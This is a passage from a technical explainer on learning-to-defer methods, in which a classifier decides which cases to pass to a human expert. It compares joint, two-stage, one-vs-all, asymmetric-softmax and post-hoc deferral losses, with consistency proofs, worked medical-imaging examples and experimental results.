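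They also showed when a classifier trained on all cases can be improved for use in a team. The gradients of the loss give the direction in which to change the classifier's parameters, and at the end of ordinary training they sum to zero over all the cases. If they don't sum to zero over the deferred cases, they can't over the kept cases either. Some small change to the parameters would then reduce the loss on the kept cases. It would increase the loss on the deferred cases, but that wouldn't matter because the expert answers them.

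The algorithm first trains the classifier on all the training cases. It then sets aside the cases on which the expert has the greatest advantage, up to the cap, and retrains the classifier on the rest. The retrained classifier has different weaknesses, so the algorithm chooses again which cases to set aside and repeats the process. During training, it can compare the classifier's and the expert's losses directly because it has the true labels and the expert's answers. New cases come with neither, so at the end the algorithm trains a separate network to predict the final assignments from x alone.

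Okati and colleagues illustrated the method by predicting a number from one input, using 72 artificial data points and an expert whose precision varied across the range. Their model outputs a number instead of a class, and the table gives the team's average squared error.

| Model trained on | Deferral rule | Team's error |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | None | 0.0053 |
| All cases | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
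| Kept cases, by alternation | Best for this model | 0.0009 |
| Kept cases, by alternation | Best for the model trained on all cases | 0.0031 |

Adding a deferral rule to an ordinary model removed more than half of the error, and retraining the model removed more than half of what was left. The last row shows that a specialised model depends on the right deferral rule.

Under mild conditions, each round lowers the training loss, but the process may settle on a solution that small changes can't improve, though larger ones might. Okati and colleagues also bound the distance from the best solution when the loss is convex in the parameters, which it isn't for deep networks. That bound grows with 1/(1 − b)², where b is the cap, so it is 25 times larger with a cap of 80% than with a cap near zero.

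Okati and colleagues then tested the algorithm on 24,783 tweets, which annotators had sorted into hate speech, offensive language or neither, and on 10,000 images of galaxies. They compared it with other methods at several caps, including confidence comparison and Mozannar and Sontag's joint loss. On both datasets, their algorithm had the lowest error across all methods and caps, at a cap of 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. Charusaie and colleagues later described its performance as matching that of the joint loss, so its advantage may be small. The tests also overstated the human expert's accuracy, because the annotators whose answers stood in for the expert had also set the true labels. Okati and colleagues chose these datasets because each item had answers from several people, which let them estimate the human loss for each item. A hospital with only one reading per scan could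 not estimate this loss directly.

### Learning only the deferral rule

Often the classifier is already in place and can't be changed, because a supplier owns it or because retraining would cost too much. Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give the example of large language models, whose retraining can take weeks or months. Their method keeps h fixed and trains only the deferral rule. With one expert and no charge for consulting them, a version of their loss for a single case is

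$$-\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)=y]\,\log\big(1-q(x)\big)\;-\;\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\log q(x)$$

where q(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the deferral model outputs, and the system defers when q(x) is at least one half. If only the classifier is right, the loss pushes q down, and if only the expert is right, it pushes q up. A case that both get wrong contributes nothing.

Averaged over many cases with the same x, the loss is −c(x) log(1 − q) − α(x) log q. Setting its derivative to zero gives q = α(x) / (α(x) + c(x)), which is at least one half exactly when α(x) ≥ c(x). The method therefore makes the same comparison as the four-step procedure, but with one model that learns only the relative size of the two accuracies. In the running example, q would be 0.56 for unclear scans and 0.49 for clear ones. Because 0.49 is so close to the threshold, a small estimation error could send the clear scans to the wrong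 reader, but this would lower accuracy on them by only four points.

Mao and colleagues proved a bound on the team's excess error in terms of how far each stage's loss is above its minimum. With logarithmic losses, the bound depends on the square root of each gap, so halving a gap's contribution requires cutting the gap to a quarter. The bound implies a near-optimal team only if the model classes are rich enough, so it doesn't guarantee one for a linear classifier in the two-group example. Mao and colleagues also proved realizable consistency, meaning that training finds an error-free classifier and deferral rule if the chosen classes contain such a pair. The proof covers only a constant cost of deferral, not one that depends on the expert's errors.

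In their experiments, the classifier was a very small network and the expert a larger one. Deferral to one expert raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.1% to 91.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They compared the team with the small network but not with any other deferral method, so the results show that the loss works, but not that it beats a simple comparison of two probabilities. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends the two-stage method to regression, where the system predicts a number.

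### Density-ratio losses

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, May 2026) also keeps the classifier fixed, but its method can learn from how wrong an answer was as well as from whether it was right. It gives each training case two weights, one based on the classifier's loss and one based on the expert's. Each weight is e^(−loss/γ), where γ is a setting called the temperature. The first weight emphasises cases the classifier handles well, and the second emphasises cases the expert handles well. A scoring model then learns to tell the two weighted versions of the data apart. The system defers if a new case looks more typical of the expert's version.

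If the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, a correct answer has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight e^(−1/γ), which is 0.14 at γ = 0.5. A higher temperature γ brings the two weights closer together. As γ approaches zero, the weight of a wrong answer also approaches zero, and the objective becomes the two-stage loss above if the scoring model also trains with a logarithmic loss.

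Soen and colleagues proved that their method is consistent for plain errors at one fixed cost of deferral. If that cost is above zero, the classifier and the expert need different temperatures. For other losses, their bound contains an extra term that disappears in special cases, such as when x fully determines the label.

They tested the method on CIFAR-100 and on sets of small medical images, with networks of various sizes as both classifier and expert. Some of the tests used wrong labels, rare classes or an expert trained mainly on certain classes. On clean data, all the methods performed about equally well. On the altered data, the density-ratio losses usually came first or second. The two-stage loss and deferring by the classifier's confidence alone both did extremely badly on one set of skin images with a specialised expert. The two-stage loss did well on a set of tissue images, however,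 when the system deferred less than about 30% of cases.

The strongest competitor was a simple method that trains a model to predict 𝕀[h(x) = y] − 𝕀[m = y], whose average is c(x) − α(x), and defers when the prediction is low. It beat the density-ratio losses in two of the altered settings but failed badly on the tissue images with a specialised expert. The method closest to the four-step procedure in these tests compares the classifier's confidence with a prediction of the expert's confidence. It usually did worse than the density-ratio losses on altered data.

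These are the most informative comparisons of methods for a fixed classifier, but they involve no human experts. The losses Soen and colleagues used require the expert's probability for every class, but a radiologist usually gives only an answer. The tests also used equal temperatures and moved the threshold to vary the deferral rate, so the consistency proof does not cover them.

### When to use which method

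If the classifier can't be retrained, developers can either compare its estimated accuracy with the expert's or learn a single deferral score. Comparing accuracies is a sensible default on clean data, where Soen and colleagues found little difference between methods. It also produces an estimate of the expert's accuracy that developers can check and refit separately. If the expert is specialised or the training labels are unreliable, it is also worth trying a density-ratio loss or predicting the difference in accuracy directly. Each of the simpler methods failed badly in at least one such setting, so developers should compare them on held-out triples from their own expert.

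If the classifier can be retrained, whether to train separately depends mostly on its capacity and the number of expert answers. Separate training suits a large network with many pairs (x, y) and a few hundred triples that include the expert's answer, because the network has little need to specialise and the pairs would otherwise go unused. Actively choosing which cases the expert labels can further reduce the labelling needed, if the expert's errors follow a pattern visible in x.

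Joint or alternating training is better when the classifier must be small, the expert has answered most of the training cases, and the expert is strong where the classifier is weak. A classifier might have to be small to run on a portable scanner or to be simple enough for doctors to inspect. Alternating training suits data with several people's answers to each case. If each case has only one answer, developers can instead use Mozannar and Sontag's joint softmax loss, which treats deferral as one more class for the classifier to predict.

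## Training the classifier and the deferral rule with one loss

Mozannar and Sontag's joint softmax loss trains one network both to label cases and to decide which to defer. The network has one output for each of the K labels and one for deferral. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its decisions approach the Bayes rule, and developers don't have to fit α(x) separately.

### Replacing the system loss

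The system loss only counts errors, so its gradient is zero for almost all parameter values and gradient-based training has no direction in which to change the network's parameters. For example, if a classifier raises an ill patient's probability of disease from 10% to 11%, the prediction has improved, but the answer is still "no disease" and the error count stays the same.

Other ways of searching for the lowest error count can take impractically long. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied linear classifiers paired with linear deferral rules on tasks with two labels. They proved that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, even when an error-free pair exists. Most computer scientists believe that NP and RP are not equal. Without deferral, linear programming can find an error-free linear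 classifier in polynomial time whenever one exists.

The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The team then answers "yes" only when the deferral rule assigns the case to the classifier and the classifier outputs "yes". To make no errors, the team needs two linear tests such that the positive cases, and no others, pass both. Finding two such tests from examples was already known to be hard. Mozannar and colleagues also wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program. Solving it gives the exact minimum on the training data but is practical only for moderately sized problems.

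Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the network's outputs. A surrogate is consistent if any sequence of models that brings the expected surrogate loss towards its lowest value over all functions also brings the system loss towards that of the Bayes rule. The definition uses a limit because a model may never reach the lowest value. With a softmax, for example, a class with probability zero would need a score of minus infinity. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* explains that a consistency bound also limits how far the system loss can be from its minimum when the surrogate loss is a given distance from its own minimum.

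A plausible surrogate can fail this test. Mozannar and Sontag extended Madras and colleagues' objective to many classes by adding the classifier's log loss, weighted by the probability of keeping the case, to the expert's error, weighted by the probability of deferring it. Minimizing this objective gives a rule that defers when the expert's chance of error is no greater than the entropy of the class probabilities η_k, −Σ η_k log η_k. For class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. Even with unlimited data, the rule would therefore give the case to an expert who is wrong 80% of the time, although the classifier would be wrong only 40% of the time.

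### Deferral as an extra class

For each case, the system chooses among K + 1 actions: giving one of the K labels or deferring, written ⊥. Giving the true label costs 0 and giving any other label costs 1. Deferring costs 0 if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The network produces a score for each action, g_1(x) to g_K(x) and g_⊥(x), and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

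$$p_j(x)=\frac{e^{g_j(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{g_k(x)}+e^{g_\perp(x)}}$$

Mozannar and Sontag start from a general loss for choosing among actions with different costs. It adds up −log p_j over all the actions, giving each a weight equal to the highest cost minus the cost of that action. Here the highest cost is always 1, since there is always some wrong label. The true label therefore has weight 1, every other label has weight 0, and deferral has weight 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The loss for one case is

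$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x)$$

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) reaches the same formula from the system loss itself. Let d(x) be the action the system takes. The system loss for one case equals

$$\mathbb{I}[d(x)\neq y]\;+\;\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\mathbb{I}[d(x)\neq\perp]\;-\;\mathbb{I}[m=y]$$

If the system gives a label, the last two terms cancel, and the total is 0 if the label is correct and 1 if it is wrong. If it defers, the total is 1 − 𝕀[m = y], which is the expert's error. Training can't change the last term, so one can drop it. Replacing 𝕀[d(x) ≠ y] with −log p_y and 𝕀[d(x) ≠ ⊥] with −log p_⊥ gives the joint loss. The same steps work with several experts.

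After training, the system defers if g_⊥(x) is at least as high as the highest label score, and otherwise predicts the label with that score. When the expert got a training case wrong, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which raises the output for the true label and lowers all the others, including deferral. When the expert got it right, the loss is lowest when p_y and p_⊥ are both one half, so the case by itself doesn't favour predicting or deferring. The preference comes from averaging over similar cases, some of which the expert got wrong.

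When the team errs, the true label can't have the highest output, so p_y is at most one half and the loss, with logarithms to base 2, is at least 1. The average loss is therefore an upper bound on the system loss, but often a loose one. If the true label is always predictable and the expert is always right, the average loss can't fall below 2 even when the team makes no errors, so developers have to measure the team's errors separately.

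### Why the best outputs give the Bayes rule

As with the Bayes rule itself, the proof can treat each x separately. At a fixed x, the true label is k with probability η_k and the expert is right with probability α. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log p_k\;-\;\alpha\log p_\perp$$

The class probabilities sum to 1, so the weights in this expression sum to 1 + α. Differentiating with respect to the scores gives

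$$\frac{\partial}{\partial g_k}=(1+\alpha)\,p_k-\eta_k ,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial g_\perp}=(1+\alpha)\,p_\perp-\alpha$$

The expected loss is convex in the scores, so it is lowest where all these derivatives are zero:

$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+\alpha},\qquad p_\perp=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

All the outputs have the same denominator, so the largest label output belongs to the most probable class. p_⊥ is at least as large as that output exactly when α ≥ max_k η_k. Deferring under this condition is the Bayes rule, so the loss is consistent.

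Take a case with three classes whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an expert who is right with probability 0.8. Dividing by 1.8 gives these outputs:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Best network output | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.444 |

Deferral has the largest output, so the case goes to the expert. If the expert were right with probability 0.55, the outputs for class 1 and deferral would be 0.387 and 0.355, and the classifier would handle the case.

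Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, invert the formula to recover the expert's accuracy from the deferral output, as α = p_⊥ / (1 − p_⊥). Here the deferral output of 0.444 gives an accuracy of 0.444 / 0.556 = 0.8. Dividing a label's output by 1 − p_⊥ gives its class probability, so 0.333 / 0.556 = 0.6. A perfect expert corresponds to p_⊥ = 0.5, but trained networks often produce larger values, which would imply an accuracy above 100%.

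### Reducing the effort on cases the expert gets right

Even when the expert was right, the loss contains −log p_y, so the network still has to learn the label. This is wasteful if the classifier has limited capacity and the expert will handle such cases anyway. Mozannar and Sontag therefore added an optional weight, here called w:

$$-\big(w\,\mathbb{I}[m=y]+\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\big)\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{I}[m=y]\log p_\perp(x)$$

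With w = 1, this is the original loss. With w = 0, the classifier learns labels only from cases the expert got wrong. This setting beat separate training in the test with linear models and two groups of data.

The loss is consistent only at w = 1. If the expert is equally accurate for every true label, the weight replaces each η_k in the expected loss with η_k(1 − (1 − w)α). In the three-class example, w = 0.5 would make the system defer to any expert who is right more than 46% of the time, although the classifier is right 60% of the time. With w = 2, the system would not defer even to a perfect expert. The formula for recovering α also stops working. With w = 0.5 and a true accuracy of 0.8, it gives 1.33.

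Whether a lower weight helps is therefore an empirical question, and Mozannar and Sontag recommend choosing w on validation data. Their training procedure is:

1. Record whether the expert was right on each case. Set aside a validation set, and split the remaining cases into a large part and a small part, such as 80% and 20%.
2. Add a deferral output to the network and train it on the large part with w = 1. Keep the version with the best team accuracy on the validation set.
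3. For each candidate w, such as evenly spaced values from 0 to 10, continue training a copy of that network on the small part. Then find the threshold τ that gives the best validation accuracy when the system defers if g_⊥(x) − max_k g_k(x) ≥ τ.
4. Use the combination of w and τ that did best.

They found that this often works as well as retraining from scratch for each w. The procedure selects the best of many combinations on one validation set, so the winner's measured accuracy will be somewhat too high, and an unbiased estimate requires a separate test set.

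### The original experiments

On CIFAR-10, each simulated expert always recognised k of the ten classes and guessed on the others. Mozannar and Sontag deliberately used a network weaker than the best available, choosing a smaller one and training it without altered copies of the images. It reached 90.47% accuracy on its own. The table gives the team's accuracy in per cent for three of the ten experts.

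| Classes the expert knows | Expert alone | Separate training | Joint, w = 1 | Joint, w = 0.5 | Mixture objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 90.56 | 91.00 | 91.01 | 90.40 |
| 5 | 55 | 92.52 | 93.40 | 93.66 | 90.40 |
| 8 | 82 | 97.35 | 97.30 | 98.25 | 94.48 |

An expert who knows five classes and is right on 55% of images raises the network's accuracy from 90% to about 93%. The inconsistent setting, w = 0.5, did at least as well as the consistent one for every expert. Mozannar and Sontag explain that a lower weight makes the system defer whenever the expert is likely to be right, which suits an expert who is either perfect or guessing. The lower weight might not help as much with a real expert whose pattern of errors is less extreme.

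The mixture objective almost never deferred to experts who knew fewer than eight classes. The network eventually fitted its training images perfectly, so the classifier's training loss fell to zero and the expert could not do better.

For CIFAR-100, the simulated expert was right 94% of the time on k of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. Joint training beat separate training by about 1.6 percentage points on average when the expert knew 30 to 90 classes. With 50 known classes, joint training reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for separate training, but it also deferred 25% of the images rather than 13%. Where it had an eight-point advantage on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, it deferred 64%, compared with 27% for separate training. In the test with human answers from CIFAR-10H, it deferred 48%, compared with 21%. Joint training deferred more than a fifth of the images in each of these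 comparisons, so a hospital whose radiologist has time for only a fifth of the scans could not count on gains of this size.

The hate speech test used three simulated moderators: one equally accurate on all tweets, one less accurate on tweets in African-American English, and one less accurate on the other tweets. With these moderators, in that order, joint training scored 93.4%, 92.9% and 90.4%, and separate training scored 93.2%, 92.4% and 90.6%, so neither was clearly better. With the equally accurate moderator, joint training reduced the difference between the two groups of tweets in the rate of harmless tweets wrongly flagged from 44.9 points to 29.4, which is still larger than the classifier's own difference. With the moderator who was less accurate on the other tweets, separate training had the smaller difference.

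The chest X-ray test is the most informative about deferral, because Mozannar and Sontag compared the methods at the same coverage. They used CheXpert, a set of more than 224,000 images from 65,240 patients, and tried to detect five conditions. The main simulated expert was always right on images that showed medical support devices and right 70% of the time on the others. Patients with these devices may have a history that a real radiologist would know. The researchers trained the network for three passes through the data with ordinary cross-entropy and one pass with the weighted joint loss.

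The AUC is the chance that the team ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Joint training's best AUC across all coverage levels was about 0.02 to 0.04 higher than separate training's, depending on the condition. When the expert had the same 70% chance of being right on every image, the advantage was at most 0.01. Joint training thus helped most when the expert's accuracy varied in a way that could be predicted from the image.

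All the experts in these tests were simulated except in CIFAR-10H, and later results with human answers are less favourable to the softmax loss. Mozannar and colleagues, who include both inventors of the loss, compared it with separate training on nine tasks with human answers. The softmax loss was less accurate on six, equal on one and slightly more accurate on two. It reached 91.3% on tweets, compared with 92.1% for separate training, and 96.0% on CIFAR-10H, compared with 96.8%. The CIFAR-10H result reverses the earlier one, though the network was different. The softmax loss was still much more accurate, at 78.5% compared with 62.1%, on CIFAR-10 with a small network and a simulated expert who knew five classes. The researchers recommend trying separate training first.

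### What consistency leaves open

The proof of consistency concerns the expected loss over the whole population, but training minimises the average loss over a finite sample. A network that memorises its training set can reach the lowest possible training loss by outputting 1 for the true label wherever the expert was wrong, and one half each for the true label and deferral wherever the expert was right. These outputs are not estimates of η_k and α. Mozannar and Sontag bound the error due to limited data, but only for a learner that directly minimises the number of team errors.

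The proof also assumes that the network can represent any function. With linear models, training with the softmax loss can fail to find a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, even when such a pair exists and data is unlimited, so the loss lacks realizable consistency. In Mozannar and colleagues' test on artificial data for which such a pair existed, training with the softmax loss gave 89.1% accuracy, while training with a new loss that has realizable consistency gave 97.9%. The softmax loss did worse because it still penalizes the classifier for failing to fit cases that the expert will answer.

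Realizable consistency is not sufficient either, since the mixture objective has it and still failed on CIFAR-10. Later losses, including those in *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), combine it with Bayes consistency.

Finally, consistency applies only to the distribution of x, y and m that produced the training data. In the example of the 1,000 scans, the best outputs for an unclear scan are 0.368 for "no disease", 0.158 for "disease" and 0.474 for deferral. If the radiologist's accuracy on such scans later falls from 90% to 60%, the outputs stay the same, because the scan is the network's only input. The system will keep deferring all the unclear scans, although the classifier would now be more accurate on them.

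## Choosing among the later losses for one expert

If a trained softmax network gives deferral an output of 0.6, the formula for recovering the expert's accuracy gives α = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, an impossible accuracy of 150%. Some later losses correct this. Others address poor training when each deferral carries a penalty, or when the model is too small to fit every case.

### Expert accuracies above 100%

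An output above 0.5 does not affect the choice between answering and deferring, because that choice depends only on which score is highest. It matters when someone uses the value of the α estimate itself. With the earlier penalty of λ = 0.25 per deferral, for example, the classifier should keep the unclear scans, since α minus the penalty is 65%, below the classifier's 70%. If the estimate of α is 150% and the developers cap it at 100%, subtracting the penalty leaves 75%, which is above 70%, so the system defers.

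Verma and Nalisnick measured how often invalid estimates occur. They trained a softmax system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate of α was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After capping those estimates at 1, they found an expected calibration error of 7.58%. This error is the average gap between stated and observed accuracy across groups of cases with similar stated accuracy, with larger groups given more weight.

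The deferral output p_⊥ always lies between 0 and 1, but it is a bad estimate of α, because a perfectly trained network outputs only 0.5 for an expert who is always right. In another test, the expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on three. A perfectly trained network's deferral output would be about 35 percentage points too low on average in this test, and the measured calibration error was 37%.

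Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all loss treats each score as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The function σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. With logarithmic losses, the loss for one case is

$$-\log\sigma(g_y)-\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_k)\big)\;-\;\mathbb{I}[m=y]\log\sigma(g_\perp)-\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\log\big(1-\sigma(g_\perp)\big)$$

The first two terms train the label scores. The last two are the log loss for fitting a separate model a(x) of the expert's accuracy. At each x, the expected loss is lowest when σ(g_k) = η_k for every label and σ(g_⊥) = α. Since σ is increasing, deferral has the highest score exactly when the Bayes rule defers, so the loss is consistent.

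Each term of the one-vs-all loss contains only one score. If the scores shared no parameters, training would split into K + 1 separate problems, and the label scores would be the same for any expert. The expert influences the classifier only through the network layers that the scores share. One-vs-all training is therefore close to separate training, except that it uses one network instead of two.

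The one-vs-all loss reduced the calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01% in the first test above, and from 3.32% to 1.68% with the expert who knew seven classes. Verma and Nalisnick also used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven categories. Their simulated expert was a network that also received details such as the patient's age, and it was right on 74% of images. They measured how far the predicted distribution of the expert's error would have to shift to match the actual one, which is called the Wasserstein distance. It was 8.0 for the one-vs-all loss and 26.7 for the softmax loss.

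The label outputs of one-vs-all classifiers need not sum to 1, so they aren't a proper set of class probabilities. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that these classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

### An asymmetric softmax

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the invalid estimates to the loss's symmetry, not to the softmax. A symmetric loss treats deferral as one more label, so swapping deferral with a label leaves its form unchanged. But the class probabilities must sum to 1, while α can take any value from 0 to 1 whatever those probabilities are. The joint softmax loss fits these quantities divided by 1 + α, and reversing the division can give an estimate of α above 1. Cao and colleagues proved that every symmetric consistent loss of the same general form has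 this problem. Capping the estimate at 1 removes the impossible values but does not make their replacements accurate.

Their alternative computes the class probabilities from the label scores alone. Let M be the largest of the values e^(g_k) among the labels, S the sum of the others, and D = e^(g_⊥). The largest class probability and the estimated expert accuracy are

$$\max_k \hat\eta_k=\frac{M}{M+S},\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{D}{D+S}$$

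Both lie between 0 and 1. They have the same form, so α̂ is at least as large as the top class probability exactly when D ≥ M, which means that deferral has the highest score. In the earlier example with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, M = 0.6, S = 0.4 and D = 1.6. The estimate is 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8, with no further conversion. The loss is the ordinary log loss for the label plus the log loss for whether the expert was right:

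$$-\log\hat\eta_y-\mathbb{I}[m=y]\log\hat\alpha-\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\log(1-\hat\alpha)$$

The table gives the team's error and the calibration error of α̂, both in per cent, for four of Cao and colleagues' tests. In the CIFAR-100 tests, a simulated expert had expertise in 60 of the 100 classes and classified either 94% or 75% of the images in those classes correctly. ImageNet-16H contains noisy photographs in 16 categories and people's classifications of them.

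| Test | Error: softmax | Error: one-vs-all | Error: asymmetric | Calibration: softmax | Calibration: one-vs-all | Calibration: asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% expert | 18.7 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% expert | 24.1 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Tweets | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-16H | 15.1 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 22.9 | 11.6 | 8.1 |

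Calibration clearly improves in all four tests, but the ranking by team error changes. In the first row, the softmax loss had the lowest team error, although the differences are within the variation between runs. When the simulated expert knew only 20 classes, the calibration errors of all three losses were between 4.3% and 5.1%, so the correction mattered less for an expert who was usually wrong.

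The asymmetric system also used less of the expert's time. In the first row, it handled 85% of the images without deferring to the expert, compared with 70% for one-vs-all and 40% for softmax, and the error rates were similar.

Cao and colleagues proved that a low value of their loss guarantees a low error both for the team and for the classifier alone. The second guarantee is useful if the classifier sometimes has to work without the radiologist. It holds because the classifier trains on every case, including those the expert will handle, but this can waste the capacity of a small model.

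### When each deferral has a price

The losses so far penalize deferral only when the expert is wrong. If every deferral also adds a penalty λ, deferring to an expert who is wrong gives a loss of 1 + λ, more than the loss for predicting a wrong label. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) showed that this small change can ruin training with the softmax loss.

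The softmax loss measures its weights from the highest possible cost, which is now 1 + λ. The true label therefore has weight 1 + λ, deferral has weight 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise, and every wrong label has weight λ. Training therefore rewards the wrong labels a little. For a case that the expert is certain to get wrong, the best outputs are

$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k+\lambda}{1+K\lambda},\qquad p_\perp=0$$

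Suppose there are 100 classes, λ = 0.1, and the image completely determines the label. The best output is then 1.1 / 11 = 0.10 for the true label and about 0.009 for each wrong label. Without the charge, they would be 1 and 0. The true label still has the highest output, so the loss remains consistent. But the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.09, and a network trained on limited data can easily rank a wrong label first. With two classes, the gap would be 0.83, so the problem is worst when there are many classes.

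Mozannar and Sontag's original version computes the highest cost for each case separately, which removes the extra weights where the expert was right. The classifier still underfits the cases the expert got wrong, where the team most needs it to be good. Narasimhan and colleagues found the same problem when they extended the one-vs-all loss to include a charge. On CIFAR-100, the small network's accuracy fell even on its training images as λ rose. At high charges, the resulting teams did worse than the same small network trained normally and used without an expert.

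Narasimhan and colleagues' first remedy, threshold correction, leaves the charge λ out of training. They train a network to estimate the class probabilities and the expert's accuracy, then apply the Bayes rule with λ subtracted from the estimated accuracy. If the charge changes, developers only have to change λ in this comparison. The network combines an ordinary softmax over the labels with a one-vs-all output for the expert, because one-vs-all estimates of class probabilities can be poor when there are many classes. The loss has the same form as Cao and colleagues', with σ(g_⊥) in place of α̂. The system then has to compare the two probabilities, since the highest score no longer determines the right action. The added cost from imperfect estimates is at most (1 + λ) times the average total error in the class probabilities plus twice the average error in the expert's accuracy.

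The second remedy trains the classifier without the charge, freezes its label scores and then trains only the deferral score. With q(x) and its threshold of one half as in Mao and colleagues' two-stage loss, the new loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]\log q(x)\;-\;\big(\lambda+\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\big)\log\big(1-q(x)\big)$$

The best q is the classifier's error probability divided by the sum of that probability and the expected cost of deferring. In the running example with no charge, q would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 for unclear scans and 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.07) = 0.30 for clear ones. The two-stage loss, which weights correct answers instead of errors, gave 0.56 and 0.49. Weighting errors puts the two kinds of scan much further from the threshold. But with no charge, scans that both readers get right contribute nothing, so at most 190 of the 1,000 scans provide information.

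Narasimhan and colleagues tested both remedies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an expert network trained on only some of the classes. Both remedies beat the softmax and one-vs-all losses at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few images. Threshold correction did slightly better than training the deferral score. On artificial data with a linear classifier, training the deferral score did better, because a linear model could not estimate the class probabilities well enough for threshold correction. When the expert was a larger network trained on all the classes, Chow's rule did almost as well as either remedy, because there is little to learn about where to defer when the expert is accurate on everything.

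### Finding a good pair of small models

For linear models, valid estimates and a suitable threshold are not enough, because the classifier may have to sacrifice accuracy on the cases that the expert handles. Mozannar and colleagues' hardness result, which rules out a fast method that always finds a good linear pair, also holds when even the best pair makes a few errors. Their proof uses an expert who is always wrong, so deferring is useless and the task becomes finding one linear classifier despite a few wrong labels, which is already known to be hard. The result concerns worst-case data, so a method can still work well on a hospital's own data.

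Their integer program finds the best linear pair for a given training set with two labels, written as −1 and 1. For each case i, let r_i be 1 if the system defers, and let e_i be 1 if the classifier is wrong. The classifier's error counts only if the system keeps the case, which gives the product (1 − r_i)e_i. Products make such programs much harder to solve. Since both variables are 0 or 1, the product equals the larger of 0 and e_i − r_i, so the program can use a third variable u_i instead:

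$$\min\sum_i\big(u_i+r_i\,\mathbb{I}[m_i\neq y_i]\big)\quad\text{with}\quad u_i\ge e_i-r_i,\;\; u_i\ge 0$$

Further linear constraints connect these variables to the models. For a classifier with weights w, one constraint is C e_i ≥ γ − y_i(w · x_i), where γ is a small positive margin and C is a large constant. If the score w · x_i has the wrong sign, the right-hand side is positive and e_i must be 1. Without the margin, setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the constraints. Similar constraints make r_i match the deferral rule's score.

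Developers can add other linear requirements to the program, such as a limit on deferrals or equal error rates for two groups of patients. The program has 2,000 yes-or-no variables for 1,000 scans, and it takes longer to run as the number of scans rises. The solution that does best on the training data can also overfit, so Mozannar and colleagues recommend tuning a penalty on large weights.

### A loss that lets the classifier give up on deferred cases

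For larger problems, the same researchers propose a smooth loss called RealizableSurrogate. It uses the same K + 1 softmax outputs as the joint softmax loss, but adds the two acceptable outputs before taking the logarithm:

$$-2\log\big(p_y(x)+\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,p_\perp(x)\big)$$

If the expert is wrong, RealizableSurrogate is twice the ordinary cross-entropy. If the expert is right, it depends only on the sum of the true label's output p_y and the deferral output p_⊥, so the network can either learn the label or defer. For example, the expert may be right when the network outputs 0.98 for deferral and 0.01 for the true label. With base-2 logarithms, the joint softmax loss is then 6.7, even though deferring is correct, and it would fall to about 2 if the two outputs were equal with the same sum. RealizableSurrogate is only 0.03 for the original outputs.

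The loss has realizable consistency, provided that multiplying all the scores by a constant gives another model in the class, as it does for linear models and many neural networks. The proof has two steps:

1. The loss is never below the team's error. If the expert and the team are both wrong, p_y is at most one half and the loss is at least 2. If the expert was right but the system gave a wrong label, that label has the largest output, so p_y + p_⊥ is at most two thirds and the loss is at least 1.17.
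2. Suppose an error-free pair exists. Multiplying its scores by a growing constant moves all the output onto the highest-scoring action, which is always correct, so the loss approaches zero. A model that minimises the loss must therefore have zero loss and make no errors.

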